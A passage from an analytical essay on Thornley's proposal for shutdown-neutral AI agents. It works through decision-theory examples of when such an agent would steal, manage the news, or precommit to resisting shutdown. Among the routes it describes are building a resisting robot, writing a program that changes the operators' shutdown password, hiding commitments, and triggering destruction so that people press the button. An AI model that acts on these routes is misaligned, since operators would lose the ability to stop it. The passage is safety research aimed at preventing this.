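where *u*ₗ(X) is the expected utility of X given length *l*, and Pr(*l* | X) is the probability of that length if the agent chooses X. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ leaves out the probabilities and uses

Σ *u*ₗ(X).

In Exploit or Invest, the two agents make the same choice:

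| | Expected utility | Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Invest | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

With equal units, the second agent acts as if every length were equally likely. Designers can change this through the Yardstick. To make the agent treat the short life as half as likely as the long one, they can raise the payment in Early to $2 and train the agent to be indifferent between this lottery and Late. An extra dollar in the short life then counts as much as an extra 50 cents in the long one. The agent will choose Invest as long as it treats the short life as less than two-thirds likely. Designers need unequal units if there is no upper limit on how long the agent might run, since otherwise the sum could be infinite. The choice of units also affects how much the agent will pay to commit itself in advance.

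*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as treating the distribution over trajectory lengths as fixed, though not necessarily uniform. Thornley compares it to someone who is certain they can't change their chance of dying at any moment. If that chance were small, they would still save money and start long projects, but they wouldn't try to stay alive.

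The agent doesn't need to believe anything false to behave like this. It can know exactly how its actions affect its chances of shutdown and have no preference about those chances. Thornley considers this an advantage over convincing an agent that shutdown is impossible. A false belief may be hard to instil, and the agent might discover the truth after deployment. Even if it doesn't, the false belief could distort its other beliefs. For example, an agent that was certain it could never be shut down might reject the laws of physics that imply it can.

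The comparison with a person fails when something other than the agent's own actions changes the probability of each length. Someone who can't affect their chance of dying will still change their plans if a doctor tells them they have a month to live, but an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ignores the new probabilities and keeps its plans. It drops a length from the sum only once it has outlived that length or become certain that it won't occur.

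Suppose the operators say there is a 90% chance they will switch the agent off after the first timestep. Exploit still brings in $1, but Invest now brings in only 30 cents on average. With equal units, the agent invests anyway. Thornley criticises utility indifference for leading agents to make long-term investments that shutdown will almost certainly interrupt. His own agents don't act as if shutdown were impossible, and designers can choose units that suit typical conditions. But those units stay fixed when conditions are unusual, so an agent may start a long project just before a planned shutdown.

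### Misconduct that leads to shutdown

A person who was certain that nothing could change their chance of dying might also take up dangerous hobbies. Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be similarly reckless, and gives an example called Work or Steal. The agent again wants money for its user. It can earn $1 legally at the first timestep or steal $2. If it is still running at the second timestep, it makes another $100 whether it worked or stole. But people will probably shut it down if it steals.

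| | Short life | Long life | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1% chance, $1 | 99% chance, $101 | $100 |
| Steal | 99% chance, $2 | 1% chance, $102 | $3 |

A neutral agent always steals, because stealing yields a dollar more at each length. Gaining that dollar costs its user $97 on average. Adjusting the units won't help, because stealing is better at both lengths, whatever their weights.

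Thornley makes three replies:

- Unless developers achieve Full Alignment, agents will sometimes do things that people don't like, whichever safety scheme they use.
- The agent still lets people shut it down afterwards. A misaligned agent that resisted would be much worse.
- After shutting the agent down, people can retrain it to care about the law. If this lowers the value of stealing at the first timestep from 2 to 0, Work yields more at each length, and a neutral agent will always work.

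The last reply is the most useful because it describes how developers could make progress. Some AI safety researchers worry that developers will have to align a powerful agent on the first critical try, because a misaligned agent won't allow a second. Under Thornley's proposal, only POST has to be right the first time, and developers can then improve the agent's other preferences by trial and error.

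Even a slight dislike of stealing, worth anything over $1, would also deter the agent in this case. Punishments other than shutdown can work too. If the user had to pay a fine whenever people caught the agent and shut it down, the fine would lower the agent's payoff in the short life. With equal units, a fine of more than $2 would stop the theft.

But Thornley goes too far when he says that this process can remove all the bad effects of recklessness. People have to notice the misconduct, and some harm is permanent. An agent that publishes private records can do all its damage before anyone shuts it down. Retraining may also teach the agent to avoid only the kind of misconduct that people caught. Training an aversion to tampering has the same weakness, but here people can at least shut the agent down and retrain it again.

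Fear of shutdown isn't a reliable deterrent for ordinary agents either. An agent that maximised the user's expected balance would work in Thornley's example, but it would steal if the theft brought in more than $99. It would also have a reason to hide the theft or disable the button. The neutral agent's recklessness does the most harm when the agent can gain a little by doing something that would make people stop trusting it.

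### Damage that does not count as shutdown

An agent that doesn't care when it shuts down can still care whether a car hits it, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal that tells the agent to switch itself off. A wrecked robot that hasn't received the signal has not shut down, so its life can be just as long as a working robot's. A life in which the signal never comes also counts as having its own length.

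In his example, Cross or Wait, a robot collects rubbish and is certain to receive the shutdown signal at timestep 5. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has a 50% chance of getting a utility of 1 at each of the four timesteps before shutdown, and a 50% chance of being wrecked and getting 0 at each. If it waits for the road to clear, it gets 0 at the first timestep and 1 at each of the next three. Crossing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 = 2 and waiting has 3, so the robot waits. It would cross only if the chance of an accident were below 25%.

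Under this definition, the agent still protects itself from accidents, but it is neutral only about the official signal. Suppose the operators decide to cut the robot's power after the first timestep without sending the signal. If the robot carries on working, it gets a utility of 1 and then nothing. If it spends the first timestep fitting a battery, it gets 0 and then 1 at each of the next three timesteps, for a total of 3. The signal comes at timestep 5 either way, so the robot fits the battery, treating the power cut like any other accident.

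This could happen when operators most need to stop the agent, since they might have to cut the power because the signal isn't working. Designers could count every emergency stop as a shutdown signal, including a power cut by the operators, but the agent would then need to distinguish a deliberate power cut from a blackout. The broader the definition, the more it depends on what people intend, and Thornley chose POST partly to avoid that kind of complexity.

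### Thorstad's objection that neutrality costs too much

A safety tax is the performance that a system loses because of a safety measure. Thorstad argues that POST imposes a high one. In his example, an agent moves around a gridworld, a small grid of squares, collecting coins. It has two moves by default, but it can press a button to get three more. A standard agent presses the button and collects both available coins. An agent trained to have POST randomises between a two-move run and a five-move run, so it often misses coins that the standard agent collects.

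Thorstad can make the loss as large as he likes by making the coins that require extra time more valuable. However, the loss is limited as a share of the possible total. An agent that chooses each of two lengths half the time, and does its best at that length, gets on average at least half as much as an agent that always chooses the better length. If it chose equally often among ten lengths, its average could fall to a tenth.

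Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins collected would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They score their agents relative to the length chosen because an agent that maximised the number of coins would have to prefer the longer life, which violates POST. Thorstad reads this as a compromise on the requirement that the agent pursue its goals competently. He accepts that safety measures can be worth what they sacrifice, as with protections for privacy, but he thinks that people who overestimate the risk of resistance will sacrifice too much.

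His objection is to random choice between fixed lengths, and he does not discuss Neutrality+. If agents in deployment are always uncertain how long they will run, as Thornley expects, they will not need to randomise between lengths. In Exploit or Invest, where the operators set the odds of each length, such an agent does as well as one that maximises expected money.

Uncertainty doesn't help the agent in Thorstad's gridworld, though. Suppose a nearby coin is worth 1 and a more distant one is worth 10. The agent can reach the nearby coin in two moves and collect both in five. If it goes to the button first, there is a 99% chance that the button works and it can still collect both coins, and a 1% chance that the button fails and it gets nothing. If it ignores the button, there is a 1% chance that the operators will grant the extra moves anyway.

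| | Coins given length 2 | Coins given length 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the button | 0 | 11 | 10.89 |
| Go to the nearby coin | 1 | 11 | 1.10 |

Going to the nearby coin is better than going to the button if the agent has the shorter life, and equally good if it has the longer one, so a neutral agent never goes to the button. It collects 1.1 on average. If the button were certain to work and the operators never intervened, choosing a life length at random would yield 6. The user therefore loses more here from the agent's behaviour under uncertainty than from the random choice that Thorstad criticises.

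Thorstad's comparison with the tax-dodger fits this case. The agent may not be reasoning badly from its own preferences, but its user loses coins because the agent ignores that the button makes a longer life more likely.

How much this matters depends on who controls how long the agent runs. An agent that drafts contracts in sessions whose length its operators choose will lose little. An agent that would have to use some of its session to ask for another hour may not ask, even when the extra hour would let it finish. The user may also be worse off if the agent's conduct affects whether people keep it running, as in Work or Steal.

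Retraining can help with Work or Steal because the agent's goal left out something that people care about. In the gridworld, the agent already ranks lives of the same length correctly, since more coins are better for the user too. Designers could reward the agent for pressing the button, but that would teach it to value delaying its own shutdown. It would be safer for the operators to grant the extra time themselves, though they, rather than the agent, would then have to notice when it was worth having.

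## Calculating when the agent will pay to bind itself in advance

A neutral agent won't give anything up merely to run longer, but it may give something up to build a machine that will prevent its shutdown later. This can happen when the agent is waiting for news and the machine would help it survive if the news is good. Building the machine increases the share of the agent's long runs in which the news is good. This raises the expected value of a long run, and Neutrality allows the agent to make a sacrifice for that.

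Thornley calls this a conditional precommitment, in which the agent binds itself, or another agent under its control, to a course of action that depends on news it hasn't received yet. An agent manages the news when it uses such commitments to improve the outcome it expects if it runs for a given length of time. Soares and colleagues took the phrase "managing the news" from the philosopher David Lewis and applied it to shutdown.

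### A coin and a mechanical arm

Soares and colleagues found the problem in utility indifference, the design that compensates an agent for shutdown. Until such an agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it cares only about how well it expects to do if nobody presses the button. In their example, the agent is about to watch a coin toss in which heads is worth 10 to it and tails is worth nothing.

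If the agent only watches, its expected payoff given an unpressed button is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds a tiny arm that presses the button when the coin lands on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. This expected payoff then rises to 10, so the agent builds the arm.

The arm doesn't change the odds of tails, but tails now always comes with a press. The agent's compensation for a press equals whatever it expects when nobody presses the button, so it counts 10 in both cases. The same reasoning works however unlikely the good outcome is. Soares and colleagues therefore warn that the agent could take wild gambles and have itself switched off whenever it loses.

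The agent can also have an incentive to remove a device that presses the button. Suppose somebody has already fitted an arm that presses it after heads. The button then stays unpressed only after tails, which is worth nothing, so the agent can raise its expected payoff to 5 by removing the arm.

The incentive to remove an arm is more worrying when people play the arm's role. If the agent has the wrong goal, the people in charge may want to switch it off just when it receives news it considers very good. The agent would then have a reason to change those people so they no longer react this way. If it can't reach its own button, it could commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press the button for it.

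Lewis used the phrase "managing the news" to criticise evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges each action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory, the main alternative, considers only what an action causes. Thornley points out that neutral agents can manage the news even if they follow causal decision theory and don't treat their own choices as evidence, because they already evaluate each option by supposing that their life has a certain length.

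### The robot that resists after good news

Thornley adapts the coin toss for an agent that wants money for its user. His numbers come from the January 2026 version of the paper. According to its abstract, the July 2026 revision still relies on Neutrality+ to keep agents from resisting shutdown.

The agent earns $1 at each of the first two timesteps, and learns the result of the coin toss at the first. After bad news, it will run for a third timestep but earn nothing. After good news, it could earn $3 at the third timestep, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down before then. (Thornley's text first makes heads the bad result and then the good one, so "good news" and "bad news" are clearer.)

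Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after good news. The robot cuts the chance of shutdown in that case from 80% to 20%.

| Outcome | User's total | Probability without the robot | Probability with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news, long life | $2 | 50% | 50% |
| Good news, short life | $2 | 40% | 10% |
| Good news, long life | $5 | 10% | 40% |

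Given a short life, the agent makes $2 whether or not it builds the robot. Given a long life, the calculation is:

- Without the robot, five out of six long lives follow bad news, so the average is 5/6 × $2 + 1/6 × $5 = $2.50.
- With the robot, five out of nine do, so the average is 5/9 × $2 + 4/9 × $5 = $3.33.

If the robot is free, building it is therefore as good as not building it given a short life, and better given a long one. This proves that neutrality requires every neutral agent that values money in this way to build the free robot.

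The robot raises the average payoff of long lives only by increasing the share that follow good news. With or without the robot, a long life brings in $5 after good news and $2 after bad news. A school can likewise raise its average mark by admitting stronger pupils, without teaching anyone better.

The mechanical arm only made the agent's odds look better, but the robot raises the user's average total from $2.30 to $3.20. An ordinary agent that maximised expected money would therefore choose the robot too. This is awkward for Thornley because he designed neutral agents not to pursue that kind of gain.

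In his example, people shut the agent down only after good news, but the problem also arises if the chance of shutdown is 80% whatever the news. Half of the long lives then follow good news, and a long life is worth $3.50 on average. A robot that resists shutdown only after good news raises this average to $4.40, so a neutral agent would pay for it. The agent would pay nothing for a robot that resists equally well after either result, because that robot adds as many long lives after good news as after bad and leaves the average at $3.50.

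### The price at which it stops paying

Thornley gives two versions of the case, one in which the robot is free and one in which it costs $1. He doesn't calculate the prices between these at which the agent's choice changes, but they follow from his numbers by simple arithmetic. Let *c* be the price of the robot, which the agent pays at the first timestep whatever happens afterwards, and suppose a dollar counts equally in a short life and a long one.

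| | Given a short life | Given a long life | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Build | 2 − *c* | 3.33 − *c* | 5.33 − 2*c* |

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ compares the sums in the last column. It builds the robot if 2*c* is less than 5/6, which means a price below 5/12 of a dollar, or about $0.42. Neutrality by itself gives a verdict only when one option is at least as good at both lengths. This leads to four ranges of prices:

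| Price of the robot | Neutrality | Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Build | Build |
| More than $0 but less than $0.42 | No verdict | Build |
| More than $0.42 but less than $0.83 | No verdict | Don't build |
| $0.83 (5/6 of a dollar) or more | Don't build | Don't build |

At exactly 5/12 of a dollar, the two sums are equal and the agent is indifferent.

Thornley uses Neutrality+ to show that the agent won't pay $1 to bind itself. But the weaker condition is enough at that price, because building yields less whether the agent's life is short ($1 instead of $2) or long ($2.33 instead of $2.50). This makes his proposal slightly better than he claims, since designers don't need the stronger condition to rule out commitments this expensive.

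An agent that maximised expected money would pay up to $0.90 for the robot, the difference between $3.20 and $2.30. So with equal units, Neutrality+ cuts the price the agent will pay by about half.

Designers could try to lower it further by changing the units. Let *w*₂ be the weight of an extra dollar in the short life, which lasts two timesteps, and *w*₃ its weight in the long life, which lasts three. The agent then builds the robot if

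*c* < (5/6) × *w*₃ / (*w*₂ + *w*₃).

If the agent gives the long life nine times the weight of the short one, it will pay up to $0.75. If the weights are reversed, it will pay only about $0.08, but an agent with those weights cares little about long projects. In the Exploit or Invest example, an agent chooses Invest only if it gives the long life more than a third of the total weight. With that much weight here, it would pay at least $0.28 for the robot. The agent will pay something as long as it gives the long life any positive weight.

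The agent would also pay more when the prize is larger. If it could earn *K* dollars at the third timestep instead of $3, the robot would raise the average value of a long life by *K* × (4/9 − 1/6). With equal units, the agent would pay up to half of that increase, or about 14% of *K*. For a prize of $3 million, it would pay more than $400,000.

A neutral agent that can't commit itself in advance won't make a sacrifice to avoid shutdown if the sacrifice lowers its prospects at every length, however large the prize. But if it can commit itself, designers who want to deter it from doing so must make commitment require a larger sacrifice as the prize grows. This is much the same problem that the Third Theorem described for agents with complete preferences and that neutrality was supposed to remove.

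### Payment on credit

Thornley says that as long as a commitment has some cost, Neutrality won't require the agent to make it. This is true when the agent pays at the start, as in his $1 example, because the payment leaves it worse off if its life is short, but it isn't true of every cost.

Suppose a supplier builds the robot now and is paid at the third timestep, but only if the agent is still running. The price then reduces the agent's payoff only if it runs that long.

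| | Given a short life | Given a long life |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 2 | 2.5 |
| Build on credit | 2 | 3.33 − *c* |

For any price below $0.83, building is as good as not building if the agent's life is short, and better if it is long. Neutrality itself now requires the agent to build, so designers can't prevent this by adjusting the units. The most an agent with equal units will pay also doubles, from $0.42 to $0.83.

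An agent can put off spending resources on a commitment without taking out a bank loan. It could promise a share of its later output, or choose a design that takes few resources to build but many to run. Designers who want to discourage commitments should therefore make sure that the agent has to spend resources early, before it knows how long it will last.

### Why the agent pays nothing once the news is in

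Suppose the agent couldn't build the robot before the coin toss. It has now received good news, and one timestep has passed. It can allow shutdown or spend some money, *c*, on resisting.

| | Chance of a long life | Given a short life | Given a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 20% | 1 | 4 |
| Resist | 80% | 1 − *c* | 4 − *c* |

Allowing shutdown is better at both lengths for any positive *c*, so the agent never resists. Thornley uses a cost of $1, but a cent would be enough. The result doesn't depend on the coin either. Whatever news the agent receives, Neutrality and Maximality imply that it won't resist in any situation that meets ReSIC, the condition that resisting is costly.

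Every remaining long life follows good news, so resisting can no longer improve the agent's expected outcome in a long life by raising the share of lucky ones. A neutral agent also places no value on making a long life more likely.

The table shows how unusual this change is by comparing the agent with one that maximises expected money. It gives the most each would pay for the same reduction in its chance of shutdown after good news.

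| | Before the news | After good news |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that maximises expected money | $0.90 | $1.80 |
| Agent that satisfies Neutrality+, with equal units | $0.42 | Nothing |

The first agent will pay half as much before the toss because there is only a 50% chance that it will need the help. The second will pay only while it doesn't know whether it will need the help.

This also affects what kind of robot the neutral agent has to build. If the robot uses up money while it resists, the agent would rather switch it off after good news. The robot therefore has to keep resisting even if the agent orders it to stop, unless the agent can stick to a plan it no longer favours.

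Thorstad argues that what matters is what an agent prefers once somebody has asked it to stop. By that standard, the neutral agent does well, since it won't resist a shutdown request after good news. But it may already have built something that will resist the request.

### The failure of Independence

This pattern violates Independence, the axiom that mixing the same third lottery into two others doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers. If an agent satisfied Independence and preferred to allow shutdown after good news, then before the toss it would also prefer a plan to allow shutdown in that case, so it would have no reason to bind itself to a different plan.

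Thornley shows that neutral agents violate Independence, using the same lotteries X, Y and Z that exposed the flaw in his costly-shifts condition. The lotteries are easier to understand as what an agent faces after receiving news. After good news, it faces X if it allows shutdown and Y if it resists. After bad news, it gets Z.

| | Chance of a long life | Given a short life | Given a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
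| X: allow after good news | 20% | $1 | $6 |
| Y: resist after good news | 80% | $1 | $5 |
| Z: bad news | 100% | – | $1 |

After good news, Neutrality requires the agent to choose X over Y and allow shutdown.

Before a fair coin toss, Neutrality requires the agent to choose an even chance of Y or Z over an even chance of X or Z, which means planning to resist. Under that plan, a smaller share of the long lives involve bad news.

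Resisting lowers the user's total by a dollar here only when it succeeds, so the loss never affects a short life. Neutrality alone therefore settles both choices. This example works like the robot built on credit and shows that Neutrality can require an agent to commit itself to a costly course of action.

Designers can't solve the problem by also training the agent to satisfy Independence across all lotteries. Neutrality implies both of these preferences, so an agent that values money this way can't satisfy both Neutrality and Independence across all lotteries. It can satisfy Independence among lotteries with a single possible length, as Thornley assumes when he constructs its utilities. The conflict appears when a mixture changes the proportion of good and bad news among lives of the same length.

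Violating Independence doesn't by itself make an agent incompetent. Thorstad mentions that some decision theorists reject Independence as a requirement of rationality. But violating it may leave the agent open to money pumps (sequences of trades that lead to a sure loss). It also gives the agent a reason to settle its future choices before it learns more.

### Whether commitments will cost enough

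Thornley accepts that managing the news is a disadvantage of neutrality, but he doesn't expect it to cause much trouble in practice. He proves that if the agent can't commit itself in advance, and ReSIC is true when the news arrives, it won't resist shutdown. He also proves that the agent won't make a commitment that is expensive enough if it has to pay at the start. The rest of his argument is a prediction about how often agents will be able to commit themselves and what this will cost them.

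He expects commitments to take up resources that the agent could have used for its goal, just as resisting shutdown does. That is plausible, but it supports much less here. After the news, any loss of resources can deter the agent. Before the news, the loss has to exceed about 14% of the prize if the agent gives up the resources at the start and its units are equal. A designer who knows only that a commitment uses some time or computing power can't tell whether the loss is that large.

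Binding itself in advance might take resources for a physical robot, which would need parts, tools and somewhere to build the mechanism. An agent also can't get help by copying itself, because the copy would be neutral too and would refuse to resist after good news. If it wants another capable agent to resist on its behalf, it has to give that agent different preferences, which could be difficult.

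But many useful commitments don't need a capable agent. A short program could check an account balance every hour and, if the balance passed some figure, change the password that operators use to stop the system. An agent whose job already includes writing and scheduling programs could produce this with very little effort. If it manages a large budget, even a modest chance that the program would work might justify that effort.

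Designers can respond by limiting what the agent can leave behind. They could require a person to approve scheduled programs, keep the shutdown controls on a system that the agent can't reach, or delete other programs before telling the agent anything important. These measures don't have to work perfectly, because each makes the agent give up more to commit itself or makes the commitment less likely to succeed. But they will also hinder an agent whose ordinary work includes scheduling programs.

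### Whether the agent would commit itself openly

Thornley's next argument covers cases where a commitment requires little enough sacrifice to be worth making. A neutral agent will make it in whatever way requires the least sacrifice, and he expects this will usually involve no effort to hide it. People could then notice the commitment and shut the agent down.

In his example, the agent can build the robot secretly for $1 or openly for 50 cents. If it builds secretly, there is a 1% chance that people shut it down immediately. If it builds openly, the chance is 99%. An agent that gets past this point faces the same coin toss as before. Immediate shutdown yields nothing with either method, and the other two lengths come out as follows:

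| | Chance of immediate shutdown | Given two timesteps | Given three timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build secretly | 1% | $1.00 | $2.33 |
| Build openly | 99% | $1.50 | $2.83 |

Building openly is 50 cents better at both lengths, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose it over building secretly, even though people will almost certainly shut the agent down before it can use the robot. This proof is about two methods that differ only in price and the chance of immediate shutdown.

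Thornley compares the two methods only with each other. Suppose the agent can also choose to build no robot. It would then expect $2 given two timesteps and $2.50 given three, which add up to $4.50. The sum for building openly is $4.33. So with equal units, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would build neither robot at these prices. It would build openly if the price fell below $0.42.

We are only predicting that the method that uses the fewest resources will be open and that people will respond in time. Open here means only that the agent doesn't try to hide what it does, because it is indifferent to being caught. People may still miss a commitment that is naturally hard to see, such as a short program stored among thousands of others, even if it is in plain view under an honest name.

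Hiding the robot can also be worth the price if people would respond to the robot without shutting the agent down. Suppose there is an even chance that they dismantle an openly built robot and let the agent continue. A long life is then worth an average of $3.00 instead of $3.33, before subtracting the robot's price. With equal units, the agent would pay up to about 17 cents more for a robot that nobody can find. The second factory example has the same weakness, since people there could correct an agent without switching it off.

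Operators can avoid creating this incentive by shutting the agent down whenever they find such a commitment, instead of just removing it. The agent would ignore the threat of shutdown, but it would no longer have a reason to protect its commitments from discovery. Operators may be reluctant to follow this policy if they depend on the agent's work.

### Whether it would rather commit to shutting down

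Some commitments might be hard to notice and require the agent to give up little. Thornley predicts that these would be fairly harmless, because the agent would mostly commit to shutting down immediately unless it received the very best news. Nearly all of its longer lives would then be lucky ones, so it would gain little from also committing to resist shutdown after the best news.

To check this, suppose the agent in the robot case can also set up a device that shuts it down after bad news, just before the third timestep. If the device always works, every long life follows good news and is worth $5. The robot would then add nothing, and a neutral agent would refuse it if it had to pay even a small price at the start.

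If the device sometimes fails, the robot is still worth something. The last column shows the most that an agent with equal units would pay for the robot at the start if the agent already had the device.

| Chance that the device works | Long life without the robot | Long life with the robot | Highest price for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | $2.50 | $3.33 | $0.42 |
| 50% | $2.86 | $3.85 | $0.49 |
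| 90% | $4.00 | $4.67 | $0.33 |
| 99% | $4.86 | $4.96 | $0.05 |
| 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | Nothing |

So Thornley's prediction is right if the agent can shut itself down almost without fail. But a device that works 90% of the time reduces the robot's value by only a fifth, and one that works half the time makes the robot more valuable than before.

Agents may find it difficult to shorten their lives after bad news, because Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. Merely stopping work wouldn't count. An agent would have to send the signal itself or get people to send it, perhaps by doing something destructive. Designers could remove the motive for destruction by giving the agent an easy way to send the signal, but that would also make it easier for the agent to manage the news.

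Thornley adds that even if the agent commits itself to resisting after the best news, it will resist only as often as it gets that news. For a single agent this might be very rare. But if a company runs a thousand copies and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of the best news, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will get it, assuming the chances are independent. The news may also come at a bad time, because if the agent has the wrong goal, the best possible news for it may be just what would make people want to switch it off.

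A commitment to shut down can be expensive for the user too. In the robot case, a perfectly reliable device makes the user no money, because the agent would have earned nothing at the third timestep after bad news anyway. But the device doubles the average value of a long life from $2.50 to $5, and an agent with equal units would spend up to $1.25 of the user's money on it.

The loss is larger when the agent can gamble. Suppose the user has $100, and the agent can stake all of it on a 1% chance of $1,000. The average result is $10, so a neutral agent that has made no commitment would refuse the bet. Now suppose the agent can arrange to shut down immediately if it loses, and people have a 10% chance of shutting it down anyway if it wins.

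| | Given a short life | Given a long life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Gamble and shut down after a loss | About $1 | $1,000 | $10 |

With equal units, the sum is about $1,001 for the gamble and $200 for keeping the money, so the agent gambles. Unlike the agent with utility indifference, it gives the losses some weight, but it counts the short life only once, although 99% of its possible lives end that way. A commitment like this is harmless only in the sense that the agent doesn't resist shutdown.

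### Machines that outlast the agent

An agent might also build a machine that ignores shutdown even when the agent has no news to manage. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software for the heavy machinery. It could program the machinery to stop safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. But an agent with utility indifference won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to do this, because it plans as if nobody will press the button.

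Thornley sees it as an advantage of his proposal that neutral agents don't plan this way. Whether they would build machinery that stops depends on whether they care what happens after their own shutdown. His trajectories end at shutdown, so his examples leave out anything a machine might earn later. But an agent that wants more money in its user's account could easily care about deposits that arrive after people switch it off.

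Suppose the agent values money earned after it shuts down, and that machinery which ignores the shutdown signal will earn another $1 during that time. The outcome is then $1 better however long the agent runs before shutdown, so neutrality requires the agent to pay any price below $1 to make the machinery ignore the signal.

Designers could close this gap by counting the agent as running until everything it has built has also stopped. *Human Control* similarly requires that shutdown include any subagents. A machine that kept running would then count as lengthening the agent's life, and the agent wouldn't pay merely for that. It could still pay for a robot that resists only after good news, because the robot would still change which of the agent's possible lives are long.

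### Replacing evidence about length with intervention

Soares and colleagues suggested in 2015 that counterfactual reasoning might prevent agents from managing the news, but left the details to later work. Carey and Everitt develop such a method, called causal indifference, in *Human Control*. Utility indifference uses what the agent should expect on learning that nobody has pressed the button, whereas causal indifference uses what would happen if someone intervened from outside to set the instruction to "continue", and what would happen if they set it to "stop".

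In the coin toss example, if an agent with the arm learns that the button is unpressed, it can infer that the coin landed on heads. But if an outsider forces the button to stay unpressed, the coin is still equally likely to land on either side. The agent's expected payoff is then 5 with or without the arm, so it has no reason to build one.

The method then adds together two scores, one for how well the agent does its task when the instruction is "continue" and one that includes a penalty for failing to shut down when the instruction is "stop". Carey and Everitt prove that some penalty size produces an agent that meets their standard for human control if two conditions hold. First, the agent must be able to obey. Second, when the penalty is large enough, the highest-scoring agents must already leave people able to tell when to stop them and must do no harm on average by shutting down. They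 add that causally indifferent agents avoid building subagents that resist correction, which utility indifference doesn't guarantee.

A similar change would work in the robot case. The agent would suppose that an outsider had fixed the length of its life, rather than that it had learned it would have a long life. Good and bad news would remain equally likely, so a long life would be worth $3.50 with or without the robot and a short life would still be worth $2. The agent would therefore refuse to pay anything for the robot at the start. The same change would deal with cases in which an agent resists because surviving would be evidence of its power, since a length fixed by somebody else would not be evidence of that.

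However, an agent that reasoned this way would no longer be neutral in Thornley's sense. If the robot is free, Neutrality requires the agent to build it, while the revised rule leaves the agent indifferent. Since Thornley derives Neutrality from POSL and the costly-shifts condition, the revised agent must violate at least one of them. Applying the rule also requires more information than a lottery contains. Two actions can lead to the same lives with the same probabilities and still differ in what causes the shutdown, so an agent would need a good model of those causes to tell the actions apart. Designers would have to train the agent to use that model, and they would have no proof like Thornley's that the behaviour follows from simpler conditions.

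## Keeping the preferences in place against exploitation and self-modification

An agent that can build a robot to resist shutdown might also be able to change its own preferences. It would have a reason to do so if being neutral about shutdown repeatedly made it lose things it wants. Decision theorists look for this kind of weakness with money pumps, some of which exploit preferential gaps and others violations of Independence.

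### A money pump for preferential gaps

Thornley takes the threat to incomplete preferences from Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose that an agent with POST wants money for its user and currently has a short life with $2. It receives two offers in turn:

1. It can keep the short life with $2 or swap it for a long life with $5.
2. If it swaps, it can keep the long life with $5 or swap it for a short life with $1.

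Each offer is a choice between lives of different lengths, so the agent chooses at random each time. One time in four, it makes both swaps and ends up with $1 in a short life, although it could have kept $2 in a short life.

An agent with complete preferences would avoid this. If it were indifferent between the short life with $2 and the long life with $5, it would prefer the long life with $5 to the short life with $1, so it would refuse the second swap.

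A cautious agent might accept a swap only if it prefers what is offered. That would protect it here but not in the reverse case. Suppose it starts with $1 in a short life, and can swap this for the long life with $5, then swap that for a short life with $2. It refuses the first swap, so it never gets the extra dollar.

In these examples, the agent knows exactly how long each life will be. In deployment, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences over the lotteries it faces, so these money pumps won't work on it. They still matter during training, and for agents that satisfy only Neutrality. Such an agent has a preferential gap between Exploit, which yields $1 whether its life is short or long, and Invest, which yields nothing in a short life and $3 in a long one. A trader could lead it from Exploit to Invest, and then to a version of Exploit that yields only 90 cents.

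### Committing in advance to complete preferences

John Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with the cautious policy, but he changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones.

In their example, John and David are sharing a pizza. They have a few chances to swap it for another with a random topping, and either of them can veto a swap. Three of the toppings have these values:

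| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees to let them trade mushroom for anchovy, and David agrees to let them trade anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair, they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so they have no gaps among the three.

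This could be a bad deal for David if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni are much more common than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let the contract take effect at random. John gives up his veto with one probability and David gives up his with another, with the two probabilities set so that they get anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer.

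Wentworth and Lorell claim that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. They conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, and that anyone who wants to use them for safety has to get around the argument. POST creates many such trios. For example, an agent that satisfies POST can prefer a short life with $2 to a short life with $1, and have no preference between a long life with $5 and either of them.

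They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and note that, oddly, John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they swap pizzas. This makes more sense if a designer or training process sets an agent's preferences in advance and the agent then acts without looking ahead.

The trick also requires that the agent can pass through C on the way from A to B. In an online discussion, one commenter noted that this is impossible when a change is irreversible, as when two people are stranded on an island and a rescue boat can save only one. An agent can plan for lives of different lengths, but once people have shut it down, it can't trade back to a longer life.

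### Petersen's rule for following plans

Sami Petersen (2023) defends incomplete preferences in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He distinguishes pumps in which an agent's preferences compel it to accept a loss from pumps in which they permit it to. The pumps described above for preferential gaps are of the second kind. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if neither kind of pump works on it.

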